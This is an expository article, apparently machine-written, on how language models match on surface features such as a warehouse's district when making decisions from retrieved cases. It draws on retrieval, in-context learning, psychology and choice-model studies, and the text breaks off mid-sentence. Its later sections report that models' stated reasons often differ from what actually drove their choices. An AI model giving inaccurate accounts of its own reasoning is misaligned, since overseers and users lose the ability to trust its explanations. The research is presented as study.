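# Superficial feature matching in language-model decisions

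## Matching on surface features and calculating risk

Superficial feature matching means making or defending a decision based on what an option visibly has in common with past cases. A language model choosing between two properties or two suppliers often has a few similar past cases in its prompt, and it may reject one option because cases from the same region or category ended badly. The alternative is to calculate the risk from the factors that determine it. The two methods are hard to tell apart, largely because they often give the same answer. Nobody appears to have measured how often models cite a shared region or category when they compare options against retrieved cases, so the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

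Take an insurer who can cover one more warehouse and wants the one with the lower expected flood loss. Warehouse A has a 0.5% chance of flooding in any year and would suffer 2 million in damage. Warehouse B has a 2% chance and would suffer 1.5 million. The expected yearly loss is the chance times the damage:

- A: 0.005 × 2,000,000 = 10,000
- B: 0.02 × 1,500,000 = 30,000

The insurer should take A. But if the prompt includes three past cases of flooded warehouses in A's district, a model that judges by district rejects A and accepts three times the expected loss.

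Risk factors are properties that change the chance or size of a loss, such as the height of the floor above the river. A calculated risk is an estimate worked out from these factors. The district is a surface feature because it is easy to read from the file but does not by itself cause the building to flood.

### Where the past cases come from

The model usually has no memory of the insurer's files, so a search step called the retriever searches them when a question comes in and copies a few cases into the prompt. Each retrieved case has a label, which is either its recorded outcome ("flooded") or the decision made on it ("declined"). Retrievers usually rank cases by similarity of text. A common design converts each description into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar wording or subject matter get similar lists, and then picks the cases whose lists are closest to the new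 item's. The ranking doesn't measure whether the similarity is relevant to flooding. Two files that mention the same district and the same trade can get similar lists even if one building stands five metres higher than the other.

The model then adapts to the task from these examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Its weights, the numerical settings that training produced, do not change, and the adaptation disappears if someone deletes the examples. After a few warehouse descriptions that each end in "flooded" or "dry", a model will tend to continue the pattern for a new description. But a handful of examples fits many patterns. Three flooded warehouses from one district could mean that the district floods, that the riverbank floods, or that the archive records only floods. In some experiments, models behave much like nearest-neighbour predictors, which give a new item the outcome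 of the known items most similar to it.

### When the district is evidence

Going by region is not always a mistake. Suppose that the flood chance depends only on the ground: 2% a year on low ground and 0.5% on high ground. In A's district 80% of warehouses stand on low ground, and in B's district 20% do. An insurer who knows the districts and nothing about the ground has to average:

- A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.7%, an expected loss of 34,000
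- B: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.8%, an expected loss of 12,000

On that information B is the better choice, and the insurer is right to go by district. The district serves as a proxy: it predicts flooding only because it goes along with low ground. Then a surveyor reports that A stands on high ground and B on low. The flood chances become 0.5% and 2%, the expected losses return to 10,000 and 30,000, and A is the better choice again. The district now has nothing to add, because its whole connection with flooding ran through the ground. In symbols:

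P(loss | factors, region) = P(loss | factors)

The left side is the chance of a loss given the risk factors and the region, and the right side is the chance given the risk factors alone. If the two are equal, a model that still gives A a worse rating for its district is penalising a building on a hill because its neighbours are on low ground.

The equation covers only the factors that the insurer knows, and it fails if something unmeasured varies by district. Suppose the main drain in A's district, which nobody has inspected, may have collapsed. The insurer puts the chance of a collapse at 10%, and with a collapsed drain even a warehouse on high ground would flood in 3% of years. Before the insurer looks at any past cases, A's flood chance is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.75%. The expected loss is then 15,000, so A is still the better choice. A's flood chance would have to reach 1.5% for A and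 B to be equal.

How far the three floods should move this estimate depends on how they got into the prompt. If somebody had picked three high-ground warehouses in the district at random, each in a different year, and found all three flooded, the evidence would be strong. Each flood is six times as likely with a collapsed drain as with a sound one, so the odds of a collapse go from 1:9 to 216:9, or about 96%. A's expected loss rises to roughly 58,000 and the insurer should take B. If a single storm flooded all three, they count as something like one observation. The odds go to 6:9, A's flood chance comes to 1.5%, and the warehouses are exactly level. If the retriever searched an archive of flood claims, every case in it flooded, whatever the state of the drain, and three "flooded" labels should hardly move the estimate at all. (The number of claims per warehouse in the district would still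 be informative, but three cases in a prompt don't supply it.)

The word "district" in an answer is not enough to show that the model matched on surface features. A critic also has to know which risk factors were in the model's input and how the retriever chose the cases.

### Two senses of "non-causal"

A complaint that a model relied on a "non-causal" feature can mean that the feature does not cause the outcome, as a site's district does not cause a flood. It can also mean that the feature did not affect the model's choice. For example, the model wrote that site A shares a district with three flooded sites, but it would have made the same choice with the district blanked out. The driver of a choice is the feature that best accounts for it, as an experimenter infers from behaviour, and the stated reason is the feature or argument that the model gives. The two can differ. *Worth the Weight*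 found that ChatGPT-4o's reports of its own decision weights were less accurate than people's reports of theirs, though three newer models did as well as people or better.

The table combines three questions about the district: whether it affected the choice, whether the model cited it, and whether it adds any information beyond the risk factors already in the prompt.

| Moved the choice | Cited | District adds nothing | District adds information |
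|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Superficial matching, in the open | Use of real evidence, in the open |
| Yes | No | Superficial matching, concealed | Use of real evidence, missing from the reasons |
| No | Yes | Superficial justification of a choice with another driver | A relevant point that did not decide the matter |
| No | No | No superficial matching | Overlooked evidence |

If the district adds nothing to the risk estimate, a decision counts as superficial feature matching when the district influenced the choice or when it appears only in the justification. The concealed version, in which the district influenced the choice but the written answer doesn't mention it, is the hardest to deal with in practice because a reader sees nothing wrong. When the district appears only in the justification, the calculation behind the decision may still be sound. Anyone who learns from the explanation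 will then learn the wrong rule, even though the insurer loses no money on that decision.

A yes-or-no table also leaves out how much weight a district deserves. A model can be right to give the district some weight but still give it far too much. In the single-storm version of the drain example, the district deserves just enough weight to make the warehouses equal, so a model that treated the three floods as decisive would be overweighting real evidence.

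### The same habits in people

Psychologists drew most of these distinctions for human reasoners decades ago. Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) separates attributes, which belong to one object (yellow, large), from relations, which hold between objects (revolves around, is heavier than). A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but the analogy doesn't depend on their shape. When two things share attributes but no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, Gentner calls this a "mere appearance match", which may be locally useful but explains little.

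Two warehouses in the same district are close to a mere appearance match, while a floor's height above the flood level is a relation. Gentner's distinction between attributes and relations doesn't quite fit risk, though, because being made of timber is an attribute and matters a good deal in a fire. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) instead call a feature structural if it causally affects whether the goal is reached, and superficial otherwise. That definition is more useful here, with "the loss" in place of "the goal".

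The standard experiment on the subject uses a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but a beam strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. One solution is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, had students memorise three stories before they saw the puzzle, one of them about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups down many roads at once. With a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 students found the solution. Without the hint, 3 of 15 did. These students remembered the story just as well, but most did not connect it with a problem that looked so different.

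Holyoak and Koh then varied how closely the story resembled the tumour puzzle. Their students read about a broken lightbulb that is repaired with several converging beams. The instrument was either a laser, which is similar to X-rays, or ultrasound. The obstacle was either that a strong beam would shatter the glass, which parallels the risk to healthy tissue, or that no available machine was strong enough. The percentages are the share of students who solved the tumour puzzle before any hint.

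| | Laser | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|
| Strong beam would break the glass | 69% | 38% |
| No machine strong enough | 33% | 13% |

Surface and structure mattered about equally at this stage. Once the students had a hint to use the story, the instrument made no significant difference (68% against 64%), while the obstacle still did (78% against 54%). For these students, surface similarity mainly affected which past case came to mind and had much less effect on how they used it. The groups had only 15 or 16 members each, and Holyoak and Koh caution that surface differences may also make a case harder to use when people cannot tell them from structural ones. They also describe an experiment by Gilovich, probably the closest human precedent for the warehouse example, in which people's proposals for resolving invented political crises shifted with superficial resemblances to historical crises.

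The parallel with retrieval is inexact because a retriever that ranks by text matches surface features before the model reads anything. A prompt that presents the results as relevant then works rather like the experimenters' hint. After the hint, the students attended mostly to structure, but experiments on models would have to test whether models do the same.

Researchers disagree about how much surface features govern human recall. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue for a course of action and could draw on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy percent used the matching film when it resembled the new situation on the surface, and 30% when it did not. But Raynal, Clément and Sander (2020), in *Are Superficially Dissimilar Analogs better retrieved than Superficially Similar Disanalogs?*, ran three story-recall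 experiments in which shared structure prompted recall more than surface similarity did. The University of Geneva's *The hidden depth of memory* reports the researchers' explanation that people turn to surface clues only when they lack the knowledge to do better. Gentner adds that surface similarity often goes along with relational similarity in ordinary life, so a surface match can serve as a proxy and bring a useful case to mind.

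Knowledge of physics affected how people grouped problems. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to group 24 mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates put problems about blocks on inclined planes together and problems about rotating things together. The doctoral students grouped by the governing law, such as conservation of energy, and took longer (45 seconds a problem against 30). In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One novice classified two momentum problems under conservation of energy because the wording was about energy. But Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*,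 found that surface similarity impaired experts' judgements too.

People can also judge probability by similarity. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave graduate students a personality sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, unsociable man with a taste for science fiction, and asked them to rank nine fields of study by how likely he was to be in each. A second group ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled their typical student, and a third estimated how many students each field had. The likelihood rankings correlated at .97 with resemblance and at −.65 with the estimated size of the field. Kahneman and Tversky called this way of judging likelihood "prediction by representativeness".

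In a second experiment, participants estimated the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that his description came from a pool with 30% engineers, the other from a pool with 70%. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer: the odds after reading a description are the odds in the pool times a factor for how much better the description fits an engineer than a lawyer (the drain calculation works the same way). One description contained nothing relevant to profession, so the correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. People who were given no description answered 30% and 70% correctly, so the uninformative description made their estimates worse. Three flooded warehouses from an archive of flood claims are about as weak as evidence. Kahneman and Tversky state that the weight of specific evidence should depend on how accurately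 one can predict from it.

These studies concern what influences a judgement. *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) examines whether people know what influenced them, and reports that they can miss real influences and cite factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied it. In terms of the warehouse table, position was an uncited factor that influenced the choice but had no bearing on quality.

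The opposite error appeared when 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some read a version without a passage about a messy crib. Leaving out the passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations where people would be wrong, so their results don't give a general error rate.

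Philosophers still argue about the stocking experiment. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) contends that sceptics about introspection are wrong about what the shoppers could introspect. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues ask people to choose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then to say how they chose. They measure the accuracy of each person's report by comparing it with the process they infer from that person's choices using computational models.

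## How models use examples: comparisons with known algorithms and with people

Retrieved cases can mislead a model because of how the retriever picks them or how the model draws conclusions from them. The retriever's choices are easier to inspect because a formula determines them.

### How a retriever scores similarity

Researchers call a retriever's list of numbers for a text a vector, and the program that produces it an embedding model. The usual similarity score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

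cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and two vectors that point the same way score 1.

Imagine vectors with only three entries. The first two encode which of two districts a warehouse is in, and the third is 1 for high ground and −1 for low. A new warehouse on high ground in the first district has the vector (3, 0, 1), and the archive holds two cases:

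- Same district, low ground (3, 0, −1): (9 + 0 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8
- Other district, high ground (0, 3, 1): (0 + 0 + 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

The retriever picks the first case, even though that case differs from the new warehouse in the one feature that determines flood risk. This result depends on the invented weights, 3 for the district and 1 for the ground. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, none with such a clear meaning, so researchers have to find out by experiment what changes the score.

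Names can strongly affect how similar two texts appear to an embedding model. *What is in a name?* (2025) describes a test with sets of three paragraphs: a query, a paragraph with the same meaning but different people and places, and a paragraph with a different meaning but the query's own names. Models were scored by AUROC, here the chance that a paragraph with the right meaning scores higher than one with the wrong meaning, so 0.5 is guessing. Two OpenAI embedding models scored 0.12 and 0.21, which means that shared names usually raised similarity more than shared meaning did. When all three paragraphs had the same names, both models scored 1.00, so their embeddings did capture the meaning.

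*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that retrievers are also sensitive to spelling, ranking a document with "US" above one with "United States" when the query has "US". If a query spells out the district's name, a file that abbreviates it may therefore rank below one that spells it out.

Changing a decisive number, however, can leave the score almost unchanged. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on a thousand financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models ranked the right answer first 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy was 62% for decimals such as 0.8 but no better than guessing for four-digit whole numbers. Models may therefore handle flood probabilities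 a little better than sums of money, though they handle neither well.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, offer a likely reason. They compared embedding models' similarity scores for pairs of numbers with the difference between the numbers and with the number of edits needed to turn one string of digits into the other. In 19 of 24 models, the scores followed the edit count more closely. Two widely used models rated 2.5 metres as more similar to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres. Opitz and Michail point out that sensitivity to spelling is often useful in search, as with product codes and dates.

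None of these tests put a region and a risk figure in the same file, so nobody has shown directly that a shared district influences a model more than a matching floor height does. That still seems the most likely outcome, perhaps more so in an archive of warehouse files, which differ in little besides names and numbers.

### Which algorithm the predictions resemble

Early studies of in-context learning tested whether the labels on the examples matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced correct labels with random ones. Accuracy on many classification tasks barely fell, though the format of the examples did matter. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels, so that a favourable review was marked "negative". Small models mostly kept to what they had learned in training, while large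 ones tended to follow the flipped labels. In *Z-ICL* (2023), Lyu and colleagues described a copying effect, in which a model leans towards the label of an example that closely resembles the new item.

A nearest-neighbour classifier copies labels by design, taking the most common label among the closest examples. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three fairly small language models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, with this classifier and with logistic regression. Logistic regression uses the examples to learn a weight for each entry of a text's vector and adds up the weighted entries. For each test text, they retrieved the most similar training examples by cosine similarity and gave every method the same examples.

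They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two methods agree on 90% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. The table has the results for GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbour classifier with 20 examples.

| Task | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Kappa |
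|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 88% | 89% | 0.86 |
| News topics (News Category) | 82% | 87% | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 73% | 92% | 0.46 |
| Offensive posts | 48% | 73% | 0.32 |
| Implicitly offensive prompts | 79% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Machine-written text | 58% | 58% | −0.02 |

In the bottom row, both methods were right 58% of the time, but their answers agreed no more than chance would predict, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two methods work alike. Even the top row is weaker evidence than it looks, because two good classifiers agree whenever both are right. AG News has four topics of about equal size, so two methods with these accuracies would reach a kappa of about 0.72 even if they made their mistakes independently. Only the agreement above 0.72 needs explaining, and part of it may come from texts that are hard for any method.

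Across the models, agreement was slightly higher with the nearest-neighbour classifier than with logistic regression. Narnoli and Surdeanu argue that the resemblance depends on how relevant the examples are. One annotator marked the relevant examples for 50 test texts in each dataset, and datasets with more relevant examples had higher kappas. With 20 examples, the correlation across the six datasets was 0.80. The researchers say this doesn't establish a cause, and they propose rerunning the comparison with deliberately poor examples.

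When the examples were less relevant, the models could use what they had learned in training, as GPT-4o-mini presumably did on the film reviews, while the classifiers had only the examples. The models matched the classifiers most closely on news topics, where the words of a text are good evidence of its topic. Copying the label of a similarly worded story is a sensible way to classify news, but its success there doesn't show that it would work for floods.

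Numerical tables are closer to risk assessment. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave a model labelled rows of numbers and asked it to classify new rows. The main tests used only Claude Opus 4.6, which had to answer in a single pass without tools. An agent that can run code could fit a classifier instead, so the results describe what the model does unaided.

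The first set of tasks had two columns, so each row was a point on a flat map. The twenty maps had patterns such as stripes, spirals and checkerboards. The model saw 60 labelled points and then labelled a grid of 400. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its answers with those of 252 versions of standard statistical classifiers. The best match was a Gaussian process, in which closer labelled points have more influence on a prediction. It agreed with the model on 91.6% of grid points, and copying the label of the nearest point agreed on 91.0%. The model and the Gaussian process disagreed mostly near the borders between regions. A second model, Qwen3-235B, also matched distance-based methods best on these maps.

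The model resembled known classifiers less when tables had more columns. On a set of mostly real datasets with up to 60 columns, the best of the 252 classifiers agreed with the model on only 64.8% of predictions, and the top thirty all agreed on at least 64.0%. Garnelo and Czarnecki then made each classifier fall back on the most common label more often as columns were added. This raised agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points, so the model was not behaving like a standard method with that fallback.

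The language model's accuracy also fell as the number of columns grew. The two researchers randomly mixed the original columns into new ones so that they could vary the number of columns and little else. Eight standard methods held steady or improved with more mixed columns, while the language model got worse. From about 16 columns, it did no better on most datasets than always giving the most common label. The same happened when they spread the two-column maps over as many as 64 columns, which added no information.

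Neither rounding the numbers nor asking for fewer predictions at a time helped. The model could read a wide table: when one column among as many as 60 contained the answer, it found the column and copied from it. Given thirty fields on each warehouse, a model may therefore find any one field easily but fail to combine several into an estimate, which would favour a decision based on one conspicuous field. This is an extrapolation, because the columns in the test had numbers for names, so the model couldn't use anything it knew about floods or buildings.

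Garnelo and Czarnecki also asked the model to explain its rule. In separate runs on the twenty maps, the model returned its predictions, a description of the rule and the rule as a formula. The researchers used the formula to draw the border it implied.

| Predictions fit the true pattern | Stated rule fits the true pattern | Maps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

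The model's stated rule was wrong on 14 of the 20 maps. The four in the middle row are the clearest evidence that the model was not following its own rule, because its predictions were largely right and the rule would have produced a different map. On the other ten, the model might still have been using the wrong rule it stated. The sample was small and the researchers judged the fit by eye, but the model's explanations sounded plausible even when they were wrong.

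### Comparisons with people

Kahneman and Tversky found with Tom W. that people judge partly by similarity, as models may. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models the same short problems about everyday events. One reads, "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove," and the reader chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove.

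People were right 71% of the time overall, but details that should not have mattered made a large difference. For example, 79% answered correctly when the item on the table was coffee, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. The models' accuracy varied in similar ways. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and human accuracy across types of problem. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the human errors, since a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again.

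Some of these "errors" are disputable. A reader may reasonably assume that nobody would mention the stove unless it was heating the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan concede that the problems are somewhat ambiguous and ask only which answer is more likely. The prompts contained no past cases, so the patterns came from training rather than from retrieved examples.

Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They identified heads that responded mainly to content, such as a painting in place of a mountain, and heads that responded mainly to the relation that decides the answer, such as north in place of south. Switching off the content heads reduced both the models' accuracy and their resemblance to people more than switching off the relation heads or a random selection of heads. Some of the lost resemblance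 may therefore come from general damage to the models, but the drop in accuracy also suggests that sensitivity to content helped them answer correctly.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, put earlier cases in the prompt and asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of products such as jam or a chef's knife. A sentence before the question presented the purchase as either a treat or a practical necessity, for example by mentioning a small reward or an ordinary shopping trip. On average, models chose the premium version more than twice as often after a treat cue as after a practical one.

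In the experiment closest to the warehouse problem, the test question had no cue of its own but followed eight example problems about other products. The researchers varied how many of the eight had treat cues. Averaged over seven open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, premium choices rose from 49% when none of the examples had treat cues to 74% when all eight did. The examples did not include any choices, so the increase came from their framing, not from copied labels.

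Sun and his co-authors wanted to know whether such shifts come about as they do in people. They took their account of people from an economic theory in which a shopper first places the decision in a familiar category, luxury or staple, and then gives more weight to quality or to price accordingly. In symbols:

value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

A treat cue should make a shopper more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. The researchers estimated both sensitivities by varying the prices and descriptions slightly and recording how the models' preferences changed. The models' choices moved as people's do, but both sensitivities shifted in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue type. One sensitivity shifted as predicted in another 62%, and neither did in the remaining 12%.

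The researchers did not give people the same questions, so the human side of this comparison comes from the theory and from older studies. They also mention an explanation less favorable to the theory, which is that the models may infer what the user likes. Eight purchases described as treats are some evidence that the shopper enjoys treats, and a human shop assistant might well recommend the expensive jam.

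### A defect or a reasonable strategy

Studdiford and Lupyan defend pattern matching. They argue that most everyday problems are open-ended and have many causes whose effects depend on the particular things involved, so a reasoner who ignores those particulars usually loses something useful. Arithmetic and formal logic do require ignoring them, and people find both hard and use pen and paper. Nearest-neighbour prediction, an old and respected statistical method, offers some support for this defence. Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that it can safely replace a language model when relevant examples are available.

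The first objection concerns which examples count as relevant. Nearest-neighbour prediction works when items that are close together tend to have the same outcome, and that depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose warehouse A stands on high ground, and the archive holds three warehouses on low ground in A's district that flooded and three on high ground elsewhere that stayed dry. The same algorithm will predict a flood if district dominates the measure of closeness and no flood if elevation does, because A's three nearest neighbours will be different. A text retriever's measure of closeness was not designed for predicting floods, and the evidence on names and numbers suggests that it often gives too much weight to superficial features.

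Calculating expected loss also takes arithmetic, which Studdiford and Lupyan distinguish from everyday problems. The strongest models in their own study, DeepSeek-R1 at 90% and GPT-5.2 at 87%, scored well above the human average and resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan doubt that these models reason more abstractly and think they have more likely learned abstractions better suited to the task.

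People don't always go by similarity either. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that in experiments where participants work out a hidden rule from labelled objects, models that combine logical concepts and weigh them by probability have fitted human learning far better than similarity-based accounts. The fact that people sometimes use similarity is therefore a weak defence of a language model that relies on it in a task that has a rule.

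Judging by similarity is reasonable for a news story. For a warehouse, it is about as reasonable as judging by district, and how reasonable that is depends on whether the file already contains the risk factors.

### What resemblance cannot show about mechanism

A match between a model's answers and an algorithm's does not show how the model computed its answers. On the flat maps, a Gaussian process, which combines the influence of many labelled points, matched the language model 91.6% of the time, and the simplest nearest-neighbour rule, which uses only one point, matched it 91.0% of the time. At most one of them could describe what happens inside the model, and quite possibly neither does. Garnelo and Czarnecki had no access to the model's internals and describe their account as behavioural. Sun and colleagues also caution that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, since other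 theories could predict the same choices.

Mathematical work doesn't settle the question either. Some proofs show that a network of the type used in language models can carry out a known learning algorithm on the examples in its prompt. But *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory, notes that some of these results assume specially constructed weights, and it describes the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question. The experiments on attention heads, which intervene inside a model, are better evidence that content influences the answer, but they don't show that the model searches for the nearest case and copies it.

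Even if a model's answers matched nearest-neighbour prediction perfectly, the insurer still wouldn't know whether the model relies on a warehouse's district or on its low ground. If every flooded case in the prompt shares both features with the new warehouse, a model that uses the district and a model that uses the ground will give the same answer. To distinguish them, the insurer needs cases where the two features suggest different answers.

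## Choice models: the feature that drives a decision and the feature named

Researchers who invent their own options can choose how often two features conflict. They can place some warehouses on high ground in a bad district and others on low ground in a good one, show a language model many such pairs and record its choices. They then fit a choice model, a formula that estimates how much each feature influenced the choices. With it, they can estimate which feature drove each choice and compare that feature with the one the language model named.

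### Estimating the driver

Suppose that each warehouse has four ratings: floor height, drainage, construction and the reputation of the district. Each rating is low, medium or high, and high is always safer. The researchers code the ratings as −1, 0 and 1 and subtract warehouse B's rating from warehouse A's, so each difference runs from −2 to 2. Logistic regression then finds the coefficients, b0 to b4, that make the recorded choices most probable under this formula:

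log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1 × d1 + b2 × d2 + b3 × d3 + b4 × d4

p is the probability that the language model picks A, and d1 to d4 are the four differences. The constant b0 measures any tendency to pick the option labelled A whatever it contains. A coefficient of 0.7 means that each extra grade in A's favour roughly doubles the odds of picking A.

An attribute's contribution to a choice is its coefficient times its difference. With invented coefficients, one pair might look like this:

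| Attribute | A | B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor height | High | Medium | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drainage | Low | Medium | −1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Construction | High | Medium | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| District's reputation | Low | High | −2 | 0.7 | −1.4 |

The contributions add up to −0.6. Adding the constant of 0.1 gives −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of picking A, so the formula predicts B. The driver is the attribute that contributes most towards the predicted choice, here the district. Floor height has a larger coefficient, but the warehouses differ by only one grade in height and by two in district.

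If the language model picks B and gives drainage as the most important attribute, drainage does favour B but contributed less than a third as much as the district did. An insurer reading that answer would think a risk factor had decided the choice.

Choice models are much older than language models, and the reward models that developers use in training have the same structure. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) fits a choice model to a language model's own decisions. The language model chooses between ways of running a hospital department, each described by two outcomes, and the ratio of the two fitted weights shows how much of one outcome it would give up for the other. The study also compares this choice model with one that uses only the order in which the options appeared. If order alone predicted the choices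 equally well, the weights would be very weak evidence of how the language model trades off the outcomes.

### How often the named attribute is the driver

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) applied the method to choices between drugs, public policies and software. The word "superficial" in the title comes from a philosophical view that to have a belief is to show stable patterns in outward behaviour. It doesn't mean that the models relied on surface features.

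Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. In each theme, the researchers fitted the formula to choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100. Every problem appeared in four versions, which varied the order of the attributes and swapped the two options, and the models answered each version three times. They had to reply with only a letter and the most important attribute, as in "A. Safety."

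The formula predicted 80.4% of the choices on the new problems. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, so the models favoured some attributes over others fairly consistently. But the attribute they named matched the fitted driver in only 61.0% of answers. The table averages the results over the three themes.

| Model | Choices predicted, no reasoning | Choices predicted, reasoning | Driver named, no reasoning | Driver named, reasoning |
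|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 85.5% | 69.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.6% | 80.2% | 47.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 81.5% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77.1% | 65.3% | 56.3% | 43.6% |

When they reasoned before answering, three of the models more often named the feature that drove their choice, and this held in every theme. Ministral named it less often. However, its choices also became much harder to predict, and its reasoning version is a separate model with different weights, so its results with and without reasoning are harder to compare.

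The 61.0% figure probably makes the gap look larger than it is. Freedman and Toni defined the driver by the choice that the formula predicted, and the formula was wrong about a fifth of the time. If it predicts B and the model picks A, the driver is an attribute that favours B, which the model can't sensibly give as its reason for picking A. If the named attribute never matches the driver in those cases, agreement on the correctly predicted choices is 61.0 / 80.4, or about 76%.

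The models were also inconsistent. Across versions and repeats, pairs of answers to the same problem agreed on the option 73% of the time and on the named attribute 62% of the time. If the same attribute drives the choice each time a problem is repeated, a named attribute that changes between repeats cannot always match it.

Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two features contributed almost equally to the model's choice. For each choice the model made, the researchers measured the gap between the driver's contribution and the second-largest contribution in favour of that choice (1.0 in the warehouse example). The model named something other than the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Naming the second-largest contributor in a near tie is hardly a false explanation, but the mismatches in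 the cases with the largest gaps are harder to excuse.

Asking the same models in a fresh prompt to rate how decisive each attribute was, from 0 to 1, didn't help much. The top-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. In a separate test, the options were plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, each with six attributes. The formula predicted 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, but the models named the driver of their actual choice 64.4% and 56.0% of the time.

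All this assumes that the formula correctly identifies the real driver. Freedman and Toni checked this with a swap test, which changes one part of the prompt, holds the rest fixed and records whether the choice changes. Across three combinations of model and theme, they found 314 cases in which the named attribute differed from the driver.

| Change to the prompt | Choice changed when applied to the driver | Choice changed when applied to the named attribute |
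|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

The formula was therefore a better guide than the model's own answer in these cases. The named attribute often mattered too, though both columns probably include some choices that would have changed if the model had simply been asked again. In many of these cases, the model named an attribute that had some influence and left out one that had more, so it is too strong to say that it named the wrong attribute.

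### Irrelevant attributes, and why a district may differ

One result is clear evidence against the idea that models will use any visible feature. In two control versions of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced durability with an attribute irrelevant to patients' health, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named this attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of answers, whereas naming one of the four attributes at random would have picked it 25% of the time. It drove the decision in only 1.1% to 1.6% of cases.

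So even these small models can ignore an obviously pointless feature, both when they choose and when they give a reason. The same may not hold for a district, mainly because a district sounds relevant to flooding and often is. A model has presumably read a lot about flood-prone places and very little about the medical significance of label borders.

*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that how a feature's name sounds affects models' explanations. Four small open models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences from tables of figures. The researchers measured the direction of each feature's effect with SHAP, a standard technique that swaps feature values in and out in many combinations and averages the change in the prediction. They also gave each model the feature's name and asked whether its effect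 would be positive, negative or neutral.

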